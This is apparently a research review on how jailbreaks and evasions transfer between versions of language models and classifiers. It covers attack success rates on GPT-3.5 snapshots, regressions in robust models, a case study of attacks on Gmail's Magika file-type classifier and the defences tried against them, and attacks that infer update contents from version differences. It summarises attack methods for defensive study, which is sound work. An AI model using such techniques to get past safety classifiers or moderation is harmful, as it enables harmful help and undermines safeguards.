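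In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found both effects in 20 open-weight language models from three families. They combined 33 jailbreak methods with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 prompts, and sampled ten responses to each prompt from each model. A judge model scored every response from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave. They defined a jailbreak's strength as its average score on the source model, and counted it as a success on the target model if at least one of its ten responses scored 0.5 or higher.

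To compare two models, they gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded the internal activations about four-fifths of the way through each network. For every prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts with the closest activations in each model. The models' similarity is the number of these neighbour links found in both, divided by the number found in either.

They then measured how well a prompt's strength on one model (the source) predicts its success on the other (the target). The score is the probability that a prompt which succeeds on the target was stronger on the source than a prompt which fails, so 0.5 is no better than chance. No pair of very similar models scored low. Some dissimilar pairs scored high, so low similarity doesn't guarantee that evasions will fail.

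Similar models might share something else that explains the result, such as the same developer's safety training. Angell and colleagues therefore trained three models to imitate the harmless answers of a model from a different family. In one pair this raised the similarity from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, strong jailbreaks of the imitator then worked better on the model it imitated. The same training had almost no effect on similarity within a family, probably because those models already had so much in common. Successive versions of one classifier are likely to have much in common too.

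These experiments concern chatbots that refuse requests themselves, and they are better at predicting which evasions will transfer than how many will. A company could still use the similarity measure to compare v4 with v5 before releasing v5. The measure needs only the two versions' weights and some harmless text, so the company wouldn't have to create any evasions.

An evasion that works on a weak model may not be strong enough to work on others. In *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) made jailbreaks on Vicuna, an open model whose developers had added no specific safeguards, and sent them to seven other models. Averaged over nine methods, the jailbreaks succeeded 55% of the time on GPT-3.5, compared with 44% for the plain requests. On Llama 3, the jailbreaks succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 39% for the plain requests. The jailbreaks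 made Llama 3 more likely to refuse, so the 28% transfer rate would have been misleading without the plain-request results.

### Successive versions of GPT-3.5

Researchers have run such tests on successive versions of chatbots. In 2023 one group combined each of 55 jailbreak prompts from online communities with 390 forbidden questions and sent the results to three dated snapshots of GPT-3.5. The average success rate was 69% on the March snapshot, 67% on the June one and 10% on the November one. The best prompt's success rate fell from almost 100% to 48%. People had written many of these prompts for the ChatGPT of the time, so the test comes close to replaying old evasions.

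The same questions without a jailbreak succeeded about 41% of the time on all three snapshots, partly because some asked for things like legal or financial advice, which the model often gave. By November, a typical known jailbreak therefore did much worse than asking directly. The fix was also narrow, because automatically rewording the prompts raised the average success rate from 10% to between 27% and 39%. That took about seven to ten rewordings per prompt, so some of the gain came from extra attempts. Three prompts from smaller communities still worked more than 80% of the time without any rewording.

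*Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2023) tested the June and November snapshots against attacks that adapt to the target. GPTFuzz randomly changes human-written prompts and keeps the versions that work. PAIR and TAP use a language model to rewrite the request after each refusal. The table shows the share of these attempts that the model did not refuse, next to the success rate of the fixed prompts. The researchers have since extended the comparison to newer models.

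| Attack on GPT-3.5 | June 2023 snapshot | November 2023 | January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts from online communities | 67% | 10% | not tested |
| GPTFuzz | 86% | 44% | 75% |
| PAIR | 75% | 64% | 77% |
| TAP | 71% | 61% | 71% |

The first row comes from different questions and a different judge, so only the changes along each row are comparable. After the November update, the success rate of the fixed prompts fell by 57 points, but the rates for PAIR and TAP fell by only about 10 each. The drop for GPTFuzz was in between, perhaps because it starts from prompts like those in the first row. An assessor who had only replayed old prompts would have greatly overestimated how much safer the model had become.

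The January snapshot lost most of the improvement. PAIR and TAP worked at least as well against it as against the June snapshot. An attacker who had given up on an old method in November could have benefited from trying it again.

### Why studies of the same update disagree

On 16 February 2024 OpenAI switched the name "gpt-3.5-turbo" from the June snapshot to the January one. Chu and colleagues, who were testing the model every two weeks with 160 forbidden questions, found that most of their attacks became less effective at that point. They concluded that the update had improved the model's safety training. Liu and colleagues, however, concluded from their own tests that updates do not consistently make models more robust.

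The two sets of results agree more closely than the conclusions do. In the biweekly tests, prompts written by people and most attacks that disguise a request by encoding or translating it lost the most effectiveness. GPTFuzz, PAIR and TAP held fairly steady, which roughly matches the first and last columns of the table above. The update seems to have blocked known wordings but left the adaptive attacks mostly effective. Chu and colleagues do not state whether they reused the same prompts every two weeks or made new ones, so their results may mix replayed evasions with fresh attacks.

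The name "GPT-4" referred to the same snapshot throughout the biweekly tests, and GPT-4's results barely changed, apart from small declines for two attacks. Random variation or a change in the judge is therefore less likely to have caused the drop for GPT-3.5.

Results for other models also depend on the attack. Liu and colleagues found that each of three GPT-4o snapshots refused more jailbreaks than the one before. For GPT-4, refusals of GPTFuzz rose from 21% to 54% over three snapshots, then fell to 14% in the fourth. Between the small chat models of Llama 2 and Llama 3, refusals of PAIR rose from 43% to 59%, while refusals of GPTFuzz fell from 76% to 68%. The newer small Qwen models resisted attacks better than their predecessors, but the latest 32-billion-parameter model was less resistant.

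Some of the Llama figures are hard to interpret. The comparison includes base models, which were not trained as chatbots. The small Llama 2 base model apparently refused 89% of PAIR's prompts, twice the rate of the chat version. Base models often fail to answer questions, and the judge probably counted many of these failures as refusals.

Liu and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 as an ordinary classifier, using fixed inputs that other researchers had made on smaller models. On one task, labelling film reviews as positive or negative, the November snapshot got only 19% right with unaltered instructions, against 87% and 74% for the other two snapshots, because it often ignored the required answer format. Its score of 4% with altered instructions, against 56% and 43%, therefore doesn't show that the update made old attacks far more effective. An assessor has to check that the plain requests fail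 on every version, not just on the current one.

### Three Anthropic models in 2026

More recent success rates do not follow the order of release either. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the response harmful.

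| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| One persuasive rewording, without feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises and templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |

The first two attacks combined succeeded in 2.7% of attempts on Fable 5 and 8.2% on Fable 5.1. Some of that rise may be due to the newer language model Franco used to write the attacks on Fable 5.1. The low rates in the last row fit the experience with GPT-3.5 in November 2023, which showed that developers can block known templates almost completely while adaptive attacks continue to work.

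Franco made new attacks for each model, so these rates do not show how many evasions of one model work on the next. The models failed on different topics. Opus 4.8 sometimes helped with exploits and ransomware, topics on which both Fable models almost never failed. Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation, where persuasion worked 46% of the time. If most evasions of one model concern topics on which the next is strong, few of them will work on it, but confirming this would require replaying them.

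### Changes outside the model

A company can stop old evasions by adding a filter or a second classifier, even if those evasions would still work on the original model. In November 2023, the researchers who replayed prompts against GPT-3.5 suspected this had happened. When they combined the prompts that had stopped working with harmless questions, such as a simple sum, the model refused those too. The wording of the jailbreak evidently triggered the refusals, regardless of the question.

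Liu and colleagues also suspected that OpenAI had added safety systems, and pointed to a company announcement from the same month. The announcement was about customised versions of ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about a snapshot that developers use directly. In their own experiment, extra safety training raised a small Qwen model's refusals of PAIR's jailbreaks from 17% to 86% and lowered its accuracy in labelling film reviews from 84% to 52%. GPT-3.5 had also refused more and labelled less accurately in November, and safety training alone, without an added filter, might have caused both changes.

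The 2026 rates have a similar problem, because most of Fable 5's apparent advantage over Opus 4.8 against the TAP attack came from how often it gave no reply. Opus 4.8 replied to 91% of attempts and Fable 5 to only 56%. Among the prompts that each model answered, the attack's success rates were nearly the same, at 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 9.7% for Fable 5. Franco used the API and could not see whether the model itself or another part of the system caused the missing replies.

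The 100% entries in the source-by-target table help to detect such changes. Suppose the assessor resubmits v4's evasions to v4 on the same day as the test of v5, through the same service, and only 60% still work. Something other than the switch to v5 must have changed, and it may also explain part of any drop on v5. This check does not work with a downloaded copy of v4, which runs without the filter and anything else the company has built around v5. Comparing that copy with v5 in service would mix the effects of those additions with the effect of the update.

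The assessor can also repeat the harmless-question test. If the system still blocks an old evasion after a harmless request has replaced the forbidden one, it has learned to recognise the wrapping, and a new wrapping may get through. If the company can give access to each part separately, the assessor should send the evasions to the classifier alone to measure how the update changed it, then to the whole system to measure how often they would work for an attacker, and report both rates.

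### Inputs that become easier to attack

The source-by-target table contains only inputs that beat an old version. It misses requests for which an attacker could find no evasion on the old version but can find one on the new. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, call these robustness negative flips, and they measure

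$$\text{regression rate} = \frac{\text{inputs that resist attack on the old version but not on the new}}{\text{all test inputs}}$$

An input resists attack if the attacker, who may change it only within a small fixed limit, finds no altered copy that the classifier gets wrong. The attack starts from scratch on each version, so it doesn't test whether evasions of an older version still work.

Researchers took seven published image classifiers that their developers had trained to resist attacks, and simulated updates by replacing each classifier with each of the more robust ones in turn. In each update, between about 2% and 6% of the 2,000 test images became vulnerable to an attack that the old classifier had resisted. In one update, the attack's overall success rate fell from 41.6% to 40.7%. Yet 6.3% of the images had become vulnerable, which means that about 7.2% had become resistant, so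 the result changed for 13.5% of the images in total.

The seven classifiers came from different research groups and used different architectures. Successive versions of one company's classifier would usually have more in common and probably regress less. The attack may also have missed some evasions on the old version, in which case those images were vulnerable all along.

Regressions are weaknesses in the new version that the old one did not have. An attacker who only collects evasions of old versions will not find them, but one who attacks the new version directly might, so regressions make a version history less useful to attackers. An assessor who tests only old evasions can report a falling transfer rate while the classifier gets easier to evade.

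A new version of a classifier can also perform worse than an old one without an attacker's involvement. *Hatevolution* (2025), a study of how hate-speech detection copes with changing language, compared four rounds of one classifier. The later three were trained on more adversarial examples than the first, and all scored lower on tests tied to particular years.

Angioni and colleagues propose a training method to prevent regressions. For each training image, it finds the altered copy $x'$ that most misleads the model $f$ in training. It then minimises

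$$\gamma\, L(y, f(x')) + \alpha\, D(f(x'), f_{\text{src}}(x')) + \beta\, I_{\text{old}}(x')\, D(f(x'), f_{\text{old}}(x'))$$

The first term penalises wrong answers, where $y$ is the correct category. The second keeps the model close to $f_{\text{src}}$, the more robust model that the company wants to switch to. The third keeps it close to the old version $f_{\text{old}}$, but only when the old version classifies $x'$ correctly, in which case $I_{\text{old}}(x')$ is 1 (otherwise it is 0). $D$ measures the distance between two models' outputs, and the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ add up to 1.

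The gains were small. Over ten updates on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the average regression rate was 4.7%, compared with 4.9% for a plain replacement, and it was higher in three of the ten updates. Over four updates on the larger ImageNet collection, the average was 1.9%, compared with 2.4%. The estimated sampling error for a single update is about 0.5 points, so the CIFAR-10 result in particular could be chance.

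An older method preserves the old version's correct answers on ordinary images but does not account for attacks. Compared with a plain replacement, in one update it cut the error rate on ordinary images from 12.9% to 5.4% but raised the attack's success rate from 41% to 84%. A company that tested the new version only on ordinary inputs would have seen the improvement and missed the increased vulnerability.

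Keeping a new version close to the old one could help old evasions keep working, an effect these experiments did not measure. The third term may make the two versions more alike, even though it applies only where the old version was right and so does not directly preserve old mistakes. Evasions transfer more reliably between similar models. A company that trains its versions to differ, so that old evasions fail, might see more regressions.

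## A worked case: the public and private versions of Gmail's file-type classifier

Gmail used to identify file types with a classifier called Magika, running the same weights that Google had published for anyone to download. In October 2025, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues showed in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* how few bytes of a file an attacker had to change to fool Magika. They then tested six ways to build a private replacement, one of which Gmail now uses. The researchers worked at Google and Google DeepMind, and several of them had also built Magika.

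### Sorting attachments before scanning them

Gmail checks attachments in stages because running its most advanced malware detectors on every one would be too slow and expensive. It first runs a fast check for known malware. Magika and some older tools then identify the file's type, and Gmail sends the file to a scanner that specialises in that type. If Magika mistakes a PDF for a Windows program, the file may go to a scanner that is bad at recognising malicious PDFs. Magika's mistakes can therefore lead Gmail to allow a file it should block, even though Magika doesn't make that decision itself.

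*Magika* (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024) describes the version that the study attacked. That version reads 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end, and uses a small neural network to assign a probability to each of 113 file types. The network learned from 24 million files and had an average F1 score of 99% on new ones. Its builders warned that attackers could use the open weights to find small changes to a file that fool the network.

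Nasr and colleagues guessed that Gmail used the published weights and confirmed it by sending files through Gmail with Google's permission. Anyone who downloaded the free weights therefore had white-box access to part of a live security system. The team also got a malicious PDF through Gmail to its own account, which required getting past Gmail's other checks as well as Magika.

### What the tests counted

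The test set had 1,130 files, ten of each type, and the team used the same files against every defence. An attack counted as a success if the classifier gave the wrong type, which is a much looser criterion than delivering malware. Many of the files were probably harmless, because when Magika's developers took samples from VirusTotal, a file-scanning service, they left out any that an antivirus engine had flagged. A misclassified file might also still reach the right scanner. For example, a Word document mistaken for a spreadsheet might go to the scanner for Office files.

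The researchers measured difficulty by the number of bytes an attacker had to change, which they acknowledge is imperfect. Studies of image classifiers limit the changes because a person would notice large ones. But nobody looks at the raw bytes of an attachment, and malware with 1,000 changed bytes is still malware if it runs. The count is useful for comparing defences, however, and a very low count shows that a classifier is fragile.

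With white-box access, changing five bytes, about 0.3% of what Magika reads, was enough to fool it on about 90% of the files. This test did not require the altered files to still work. When the team added that requirement, using seven common formats, 90% success took 13 bytes. The tests of the replacements cover all 113 types and seem not to require working files, so a real attacker would probably need to make more changes than in those tests.

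### Retraining, redesigning and hiding the input

In these tests the attacker has the public version and knows how Google trained the private one, except for the random choices in training and any secrets. The attacker also has similar data for training surrogate models. The team collected 20 million files for this purpose.

Google's easiest option was to train the same classifier again with a new random seed, which changes the network's starting weights and the order of the training examples. With ten bytes changed, files that fooled one such model fooled another only 35% of the time, while an attacker who had the target's weights succeeded about 90% of the time. But when an attacker without the weights trained more models and searched for changes that fooled all of them, the success rate approached that of an attacker who had the weights.

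Changing the architecture reduced transfer from a single public model more than changing the seed did. The attacker then used surrogates of varying depth and layer size, which again raised the success rate, though Nasr and colleagues note that success was not guaranteed.

The team also tried hiding which bytes the private version reads. It still read 1,536 bytes in three slices, but their positions and lengths were secret. Files prepared on the public version then worked much less often. When the attacker trained up to 4,096 surrogates with randomly chosen slices, success rose above 90%. An attacker who first used queries to narrow down the positions needed less computing power. The slices could move by only a few hundred bytes, so some surrogates probably read nearly the same bytes as the target.

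Fratantonio and colleagues took six days and 21 hours to train Magika on one consumer graphics card. At that rate, training 4,096 surrogates would take 77 years on one card, or four weeks on 1,000 cards. Magika was already very accurate after a few of its 30 passes through the training data, so an attacker could probably train each surrogate for much less time.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds altered inputs with the correct labels to the training data. The team made these inputs by attacking the public version, changing up to 5, 10 or 15 bytes per file. The private version then resisted small changes better, but attacks that changed more bytes than the training had covered began to succeed almost every time.

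Accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97% when the training covered 10 changed bytes, and to below 90% when it covered 15. Magika handles hundreds of billions of files a week. If accuracy also fell by two percentage points on real traffic, which has a different mix of file types from the test set, Magika would make two billion more errors per 100 billion files. An attacker could also train surrogates in the same way. The researchers did not take this defence any further.

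### Training the gradients apart

Because transfer depends on similar gradients, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, proposed training the gradients apart, a method they call similarity unpairing. They had in mind companies that run a large model on their servers and put a smaller version of it on users' devices. The company retrains the model it is going to publish so that it stays accurate but becomes a poor guide to the private one. For Magika, the training minimised

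$$L\big(y, f_{\text{public}}(x)\big) + \lambda \cos\theta(x)$$

The first term penalises predictions that differ from $y$, the file's true type. The second term penalises similarity between the two models' gradients for file $x$. The angle between those gradients is $\theta(x)$, and the penalty is larger when they point the same way. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts relative to the first.

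Hong and colleagues tested the method on a classifier of small photographs, against an attacker who used the published model to guide queries to the private one. Without unpairing, the attacker always succeeded and needed 29 queries on average. With unpairing, the attacker succeeded on only 15% of images within 4,000 queries, and the published model's accuracy fell from 92% to 91%. Raising $\lambda$ tenfold reduced accuracy to 72% and brought the attacker's success rate back up to 97%.

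Unpairing hardly affected the accuracy of Magika's public version and made its weaknesses less likely to carry over to the private one. But an attacker who knows the method can use it to make many differently unpaired copies of the public version. With more copies, the attacker needed to change far fewer bytes to succeed 90% of the time.

A company also has to apply the method before it releases the public model, because the method changes that model and the company cannot retrain copies that people have already downloaded. Magika's weights were already public, so Google would instead have had to train a new private version to differ from the public one.

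### One round of encryption

Google's deployed version scrambles the file's bytes with a secret key before the classifier reads them. The classifier is trained on scrambled files, so its weights work only with that key. Researchers had already tried secret keys on image classifiers. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) based its defence on Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows everything about it except the key. *Sitatapatra* (Shumailov, Gao and colleagues, 2019) gave each copy of a network its own key, so that an attack developed on one copy would be less likely to work on another.

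Gmail's version uses the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a common cipher that works on blocks of 16 bytes. The 1,536 bytes that Magika reads make 96 blocks. AES substitutes and mixes the bytes in each block in repeated rounds. Normal AES encryption uses at least ten rounds, but Gmail's classifier uses one.

More rounds of encryption would leave the classifier too little to learn from. In a standard round, changing one byte of a block alters four bytes of the result, and after two rounds it alters all 16. After full encryption, two nearly identical blocks look unrelated. Accuracy dropped significantly with more rounds, but a single round reduced it only slightly and was enough to stop most attacks from transferring.

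The team also encrypted each block separately. If two PDFs contain the same block, it is still identical in both after encryption, so the classifier can learn to recognise it. Mixing each block with the one before it reduced accuracy too much. One round of encryption adds less than a microsecond per file, compared with the six milliseconds or so that Magika takes per file when processing files in bulk.

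To test the defence, Nasr and colleagues trained 512 surrogates with different keys and seeds and looked for changes that fooled all of them. Even with 50 bytes changed, the attack fooled the private version only 20% of the time. Random guessing had worked against the hidden slices because there were few possibilities, but 512 guesses cover a negligible share of the at least $2^{128}$ possible AES keys. The attack on the hidden slices had used up to eight times as many surrogates, so the two results are not fully comparable. But some of the 20% may not be due to transfer, because changing many bytes at random also sometimes fools the classifier.

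### What the public version contributed

Nasr and colleagues conclude that having the open-source version gives an attacker "no advantage" against a defence like theirs. Their tests don't quite establish this, because they don't compare that attacker with one who lacks the public version. The results do limit the history advantage, which cannot be larger than the success rate with the history. For this attack, it is at most 20 percentage points when the attacker changes 50 bytes. A better attack might raise that limit.

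If Google had only retrained Magika with a new seed, the history advantage might also have been small, but for a less reassuring reason. The old public weights would have been about as useful to an attacker as one more surrogate, so an attacker with many surrogates would have lost little without them. The published architecture and training method probably helped more, because they let the attacker build good surrogates. An assessor could measure the two effects separately by testing one attacker who lacks only the public weights and another who must also guess the architecture and training method.

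Hong and colleagues' experiments on photographs allow part of this comparison. Their "vulnerability increase" measure resembles the history advantage, but its baseline attacker can only make queries. Each attacker could make up to 4,000 queries per image.

| What the attacker has besides queries | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the private model | 100% | 14 |
| New model with the same architecture, trained from scratch | 82% | 864 |
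| No model | 28% | 3,047 |
| Published model after unpairing | 15% | 3,412 |

By the paper's definition, publishing an exact copy increases vulnerability by 72 points. But an attacker could gain 54 of those points by training a new model, so the history advantage is 18 points. The exact copy makes a bigger difference to the number of queries, which falls from 864 to 14.

The attacker in the last row does worse than one with no model. An attacker can always ignore the unpaired model, so the 15% shows only how badly it misleads someone who relies on it.

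Hong and colleagues left open whether publishing several successive models would help attackers more than publishing one. The Magika study doesn't settle this either, since its attacker has one public version and makes all the other models. The month after the study, Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) introduced another public version, which recognises more than 200 file types.

### Queries, large changes and stolen keys

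The 20% figure applies to an attacker who prepares files on surrogates. An attacker who can search for weaknesses by querying the private classifier directly does better, and Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough search could defeat the defence. Changing a large number of bytes could also defeat it, and this may take a malware author very little effort.

An attacker who steals both the key and the weights has white-box access again. The weights alone might be enough. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (Rusu, Calian and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that broke an earlier secret-key defence for images using the weights but not the key. After a theft, Google would have to retrain the classifier, because the old weights don't work with a new key. Retraining is practical for a model that trains in a week on one graphics card, but Google would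 first have to notice the theft.

Nobody knows whether the method would work for text moderation. Nasr and colleagues think it works for Magika because file types differ so much that a classifier can tell them apart even when the input is scrambled. They warn that the method could greatly reduce accuracy on tasks with subtler patterns. Text moderation may be one of these, since a single word can be the difference between a harmful request and a harmless one. Many text classifiers also start from a language model trained on ordinary text, as Sangfor's guardrail does, and scrambling the input would make much of that training useless.

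### Publishing after the attack

The researchers still favour open-sourcing. They accept that publishing Magika may have made attacks easier, but argue that it also lets outsiders study a real system and develop better defences. They released the code for their defence and kept the attack code private, though universities can request it.

Google still publishes Magika and, according to the project page, Google's *Magika*, still uses it to route files for Gmail, Drive and Safe Browsing. Gmail's version now has different weights, so downloading the public version no longer gives an attacker white-box access to Gmail's. The case is only modest evidence that openness helped to find the weakness, because the people who found it worked for Google and could have studied the weights even if the company had never published them.

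## Testing what the difference between two versions reveals

An attacker who can query two versions of a classifier can replay old evasions and also look for inputs on which the versions disagree. These disagreements are clues to what the company changed. Update leakage is what an outsider learns about an update this way, such as its topic, the kind of attack it targeted, or even individual training examples.

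### Ten probes

The basic test sends the same inputs to both versions and compares the scores. Suppose an outsider sends ten probes to v4 and v5 of an invented classifier that blocks at a score of 0.5:

| Probe | v4 | v5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling, forbidden request | 0.31 | 0.88 | +0.57 |
| Gambling, another forbidden request | 0.42 | 0.91 | +0.49 |
| Gambling, harmless question about the law | 0.12 | 0.35 | +0.23 |
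| Weapons, forbidden request | 0.93 | 0.95 | +0.02 |
| Weapons, another forbidden request | 0.81 | 0.78 | −0.03 |
| Hate speech | 0.88 | 0.90 | +0.02 |
| Fraud, forbidden request | 0.64 | 0.71 | +0.07 |
| Fraud, another forbidden request | 0.70 | 0.68 | −0.02 |
| Cooking, harmless | 0.02 | 0.03 | +0.01 |
| Sport, harmless | 0.05 | 0.09 | +0.04 |

Scores on the three gambling probes rose by 0.43 on average, and scores on the other seven by about 0.02. If the changes were unrelated to topic, those three would show the largest rises only once in 120 times. The outsider can be fairly confident that the update was about gambling.

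Someone who sees only the decisions would reach the same conclusion, because the only two that changed are about gambling. The scores also show that v5 comes closer to blocking the harmless question about the law.

Retraining with a new random seed changes scores a little even when the data stay the same. A company can measure this noise by training v4 twice and sending both copies the same probes. An outsider has to estimate it from topics that probably didn't change. Probes also reveal changes only on topics the outsider thought to include, which is a bigger limitation. Without the gambling probes, this outsider would have seen seven small changes and learned nothing from them.

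### Reconstructing the data behind an update

In *Updates-Leak*, Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to interpret such differences. Their attacker sends 100 random images to an image classifier before and after an update and subtracts one set of scores from the other. With ten categories, this gives 1,000 numbers. To interpret them, the attacker trains a surrogate model, makes 10,000 separate updates to it with known data, and records the differences each update causes. The network then learns to infer the data from the differences.

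When the update consisted of a single image, the network correctly identified the image's category 96% of the time for small photographs and 68% for handwritten digits, compared with about 10% for random guessing. It could also produce a rough copy of the image. For photographs, the copy's error was less than half that of a random picture from the same category.

Larger updates revealed much less about each image. When the update contained 100 photographs, the network identified the most common category 29% of the time. Its reconstructions of 100 digits were only 5.5% better than the average image of each digit.

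These conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the classifier's architecture and had similar data. The simulated company also continued training the old version on the new images alone, and never used more than 100 of them. Salem and colleagues relaxed some of these conditions. On a dataset of visits to places in New York, the attacker's accuracy for single examples fell only from 97% to 89% when the surrogate learned from Los Angeles data instead. They did not test updates like Sangfor's, which are much larger and probably mix new data with old. Individual examples should be much harder to recover from such updates.

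### Differential score and differential rank

Language models can reveal the text of an update more directly, because an outsider can see which words they expect next. Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, assume an attacker who sees the probability that each version gives to every possible next token (a word or part of one). The attacker needs no surrogate and no idea of what the update contained. The differential score of a phrase adds up how much more probable each of its tokens has become:

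$$DS(t_1 \dots t_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\, p_{\text{new}}(t_i \mid t_1 \dots t_{i-1}) - p_{\text{old}}(t_i \mid t_1 \dots t_{i-1}) \,\big]$$

Suppose the old version gives the three words of a phrase probabilities of 0.01, 0.10 and 0.05, and the new one gives them 0.02, 0.70 and 0.85. The differential score is 0.01 + 0.60 + 0.80 = 1.41, out of a maximum of 3. A relative variant divides each increase by the old probability, which gives 1 + 6 + 16 = 23. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found that the relative variant was less affected by random differences between training runs.

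A phrase's differential rank is the number of phrases of the same length that have a higher differential score, so the most exposed phrase has rank 0. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{20}$ five-word phrases, which is too many to score, so the attacker builds phrases one word at a time and keeps only the highest-scoring candidates at each step. This search can miss high-scoring phrases, so a phrase's true rank may be a larger number than the estimate.

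To test the method, the researchers planted five-word phrases in the training data, and the search recovered most of them. They inserted one phrase made of rare words five times into 20 million tokens of Reddit comments, and it had a differential score of 2.83 out of 5. A phrase that mixed common and rare words scored 0.23.

They also retrained a model from scratch after adding messages from a hockey discussion group, which made up about 1% of the data. The top phrases included "National Hockey League champions", so an attacker would have learned the topic without guessing it. In another experiment, they added messages about Middle Eastern politics and searched for sentences starting from the word "Turkey". A sentence that appeared only six times in the new data ranked second when they compared the two versions, but was not in the top 10,000 when they searched the new version alone. The old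 version made the difference here, although this is only one sentence.

Most moderation classifiers return a decision or a few scores rather than text, so an outsider cannot calculate these measures for them. An attacker might still use the same search method, building inputs word by word and keeping those whose "block" score changed most between versions. The attacker would then not need a list of topics. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues did not test this method on a classifier.

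### Comparing the inside of two versions

An attacker with the weights of both versions may not need probes on the right topic. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares language models before and after training on one narrow subject. The researchers gave both versions 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in their activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it reads, over the first five tokens. When they added a magnified copy of that difference to the trained model's activations, the model wrote text resembling its training data. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking answered a request for a joke with a cake recipe.

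An AI agent with these results identified the general purpose of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only send prompts to both versions. On specific details, it did over 30 times better. The comparison measures the benefit of white-box access, since all the agents had both versions.

The 33 models in the study had learned from unusually uniform data. Mixing unrelated text into the training mostly removed the traces, though sometimes the model also learned the intended lesson less well. Companies that keep old data in each training run, as Sangfor does, probably leave weaker traces. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) examines whether a system trained to describe one model's activations in words can also describe the difference between two models. For this to work, the system's description of the difference has to match how its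 descriptions of the two models' activations differ.

### Two versions compared with the new one alone

Hui, Farokhi and Ohrimenko (2023), in *Information Leakage from Data Updates in Machine Learning Models*, measured how much more an attacker learns from having the old version as well as the new one. They changed one detail in a person's record, such as marital status, and retrained a model that predicts income or loan repayment. The attacker knows the rest of the record and tries every possible value of the changed detail. An attacker with only the new version picks the value that makes the model most confident in the correct prediction, while an attacker with both versions picks the value for which that confidence rose most between the old version and the new.

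| Change to one record | Success with new version only | Success with both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Married to divorced | 12% | 32% |
| Married to separated | 51% | 43% |
| Unmarried to married | 6% | 38% |
| California to New York | 0% | 6% |
| California to South Dakota | 0% | 65% |

Having both versions helped in all but one of the 19 kinds of change Hui and colleagues tested, and rare values such as South Dakota were the easiest to infer. But these figures probably overstate the advantage of having both versions. There were five possible marital statuses, so a random guess would be right 20% of the time. The attacker with one version did worse than that in two of the three rows for marital status, guessing "widowed" or "separated" for 77% of people when only 4% of the records had either status. The researchers deliberately gave the attacker no knowledge of how common each value is,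 and an attacker with one version and that knowledge might have done much better.

The attack succeeded more often when several records were changed in the same way. For the change from California to New York, its success rate rose from 6% with one record to 29% with ten. Changing several records is more like a moderation update, since a company normally adds many examples to train the same behavior.

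It was harder to tell which records had changed. When the researchers changed 2,740 of 27,403 records, the attacker with both versions found 35% of the changed ones, compared with 11% for the attacker with one. But the attacker with both versions also wrongly flagged 26% of the unchanged records, compared with 8% for the other. These rates imply that about 13% of either attacker's guesses were right, so having the old version didn't make a guess more reliable. Random guesses would have been right 10% of the time.

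For the census data, both versions used the same random seed. Success rates fell when the seeds differed, though an attacker with both versions still did better than one with only one version. An assessor should therefore change the seed between versions if the company does.

### From pairs to sequences

A second release can reveal a lot when it is compared with the first. For example, suppose a company publishes the average of 1,000 numbers, which is 50, then adds ten more and publishes a new average of 50.2. The total has risen from 50,000 to 50,702, so the ten new numbers must average 70.2. Someone who saw only the second average would learn almost nothing about those ten numbers.

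*How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models* applies the same idea to classifiers. For each version, it calculates a score that suggests whether an example was in the training data, then uses the difference or ratio of the two scores. On pictures of clothing, an attacker who saw only the updated model could tell whether an image belonged to the update with 52% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. With both versions, accuracy was 79% for an update of ten images and 70% for one of 320.

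The attack also worked better when the new data differed sharply from the old, because the model had to change more to fit the new data. Updating a classifier to catch a new kind of attack may therefore leak more than a routine update.

With several updates, the attacker can compare the first and last versions, or compare each neighbouring pair to find out which update contained the example. On small photographs, the attacker correctly identified both whether an image had been added and in which update 51% of the time with two updates and 38% with eight, compared with 25% and 6% for random guessing. With more updates, there were more possible answers, but the attacker beat guessing by a wider margin.

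A longer history is not always more useful. For averages, *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (Michel, Basu and Kaufmann, 2026) proved that if an attacker knows when an example might have been added, only the versions immediately before and after that point are useful. In the example with averages, knowing what the company published a year earlier would not help anyone work out the 70.2.

Michel and colleagues used an approximation to extend the attack to neural networks, mainly for audits. The auditor adds a marked example at a chosen update and checks how reliably the attack detects it. A company could do the same with its classifier, because it knows exactly when it added each example.

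### When an example entered and left

Outsiders rarely know when a company added an example to the training set, and companies also remove data. In November 2026, Fu and colleagues described an attack that uses the whole sequence of versions to infer when an example was added, when it was removed, and whether it was added again.

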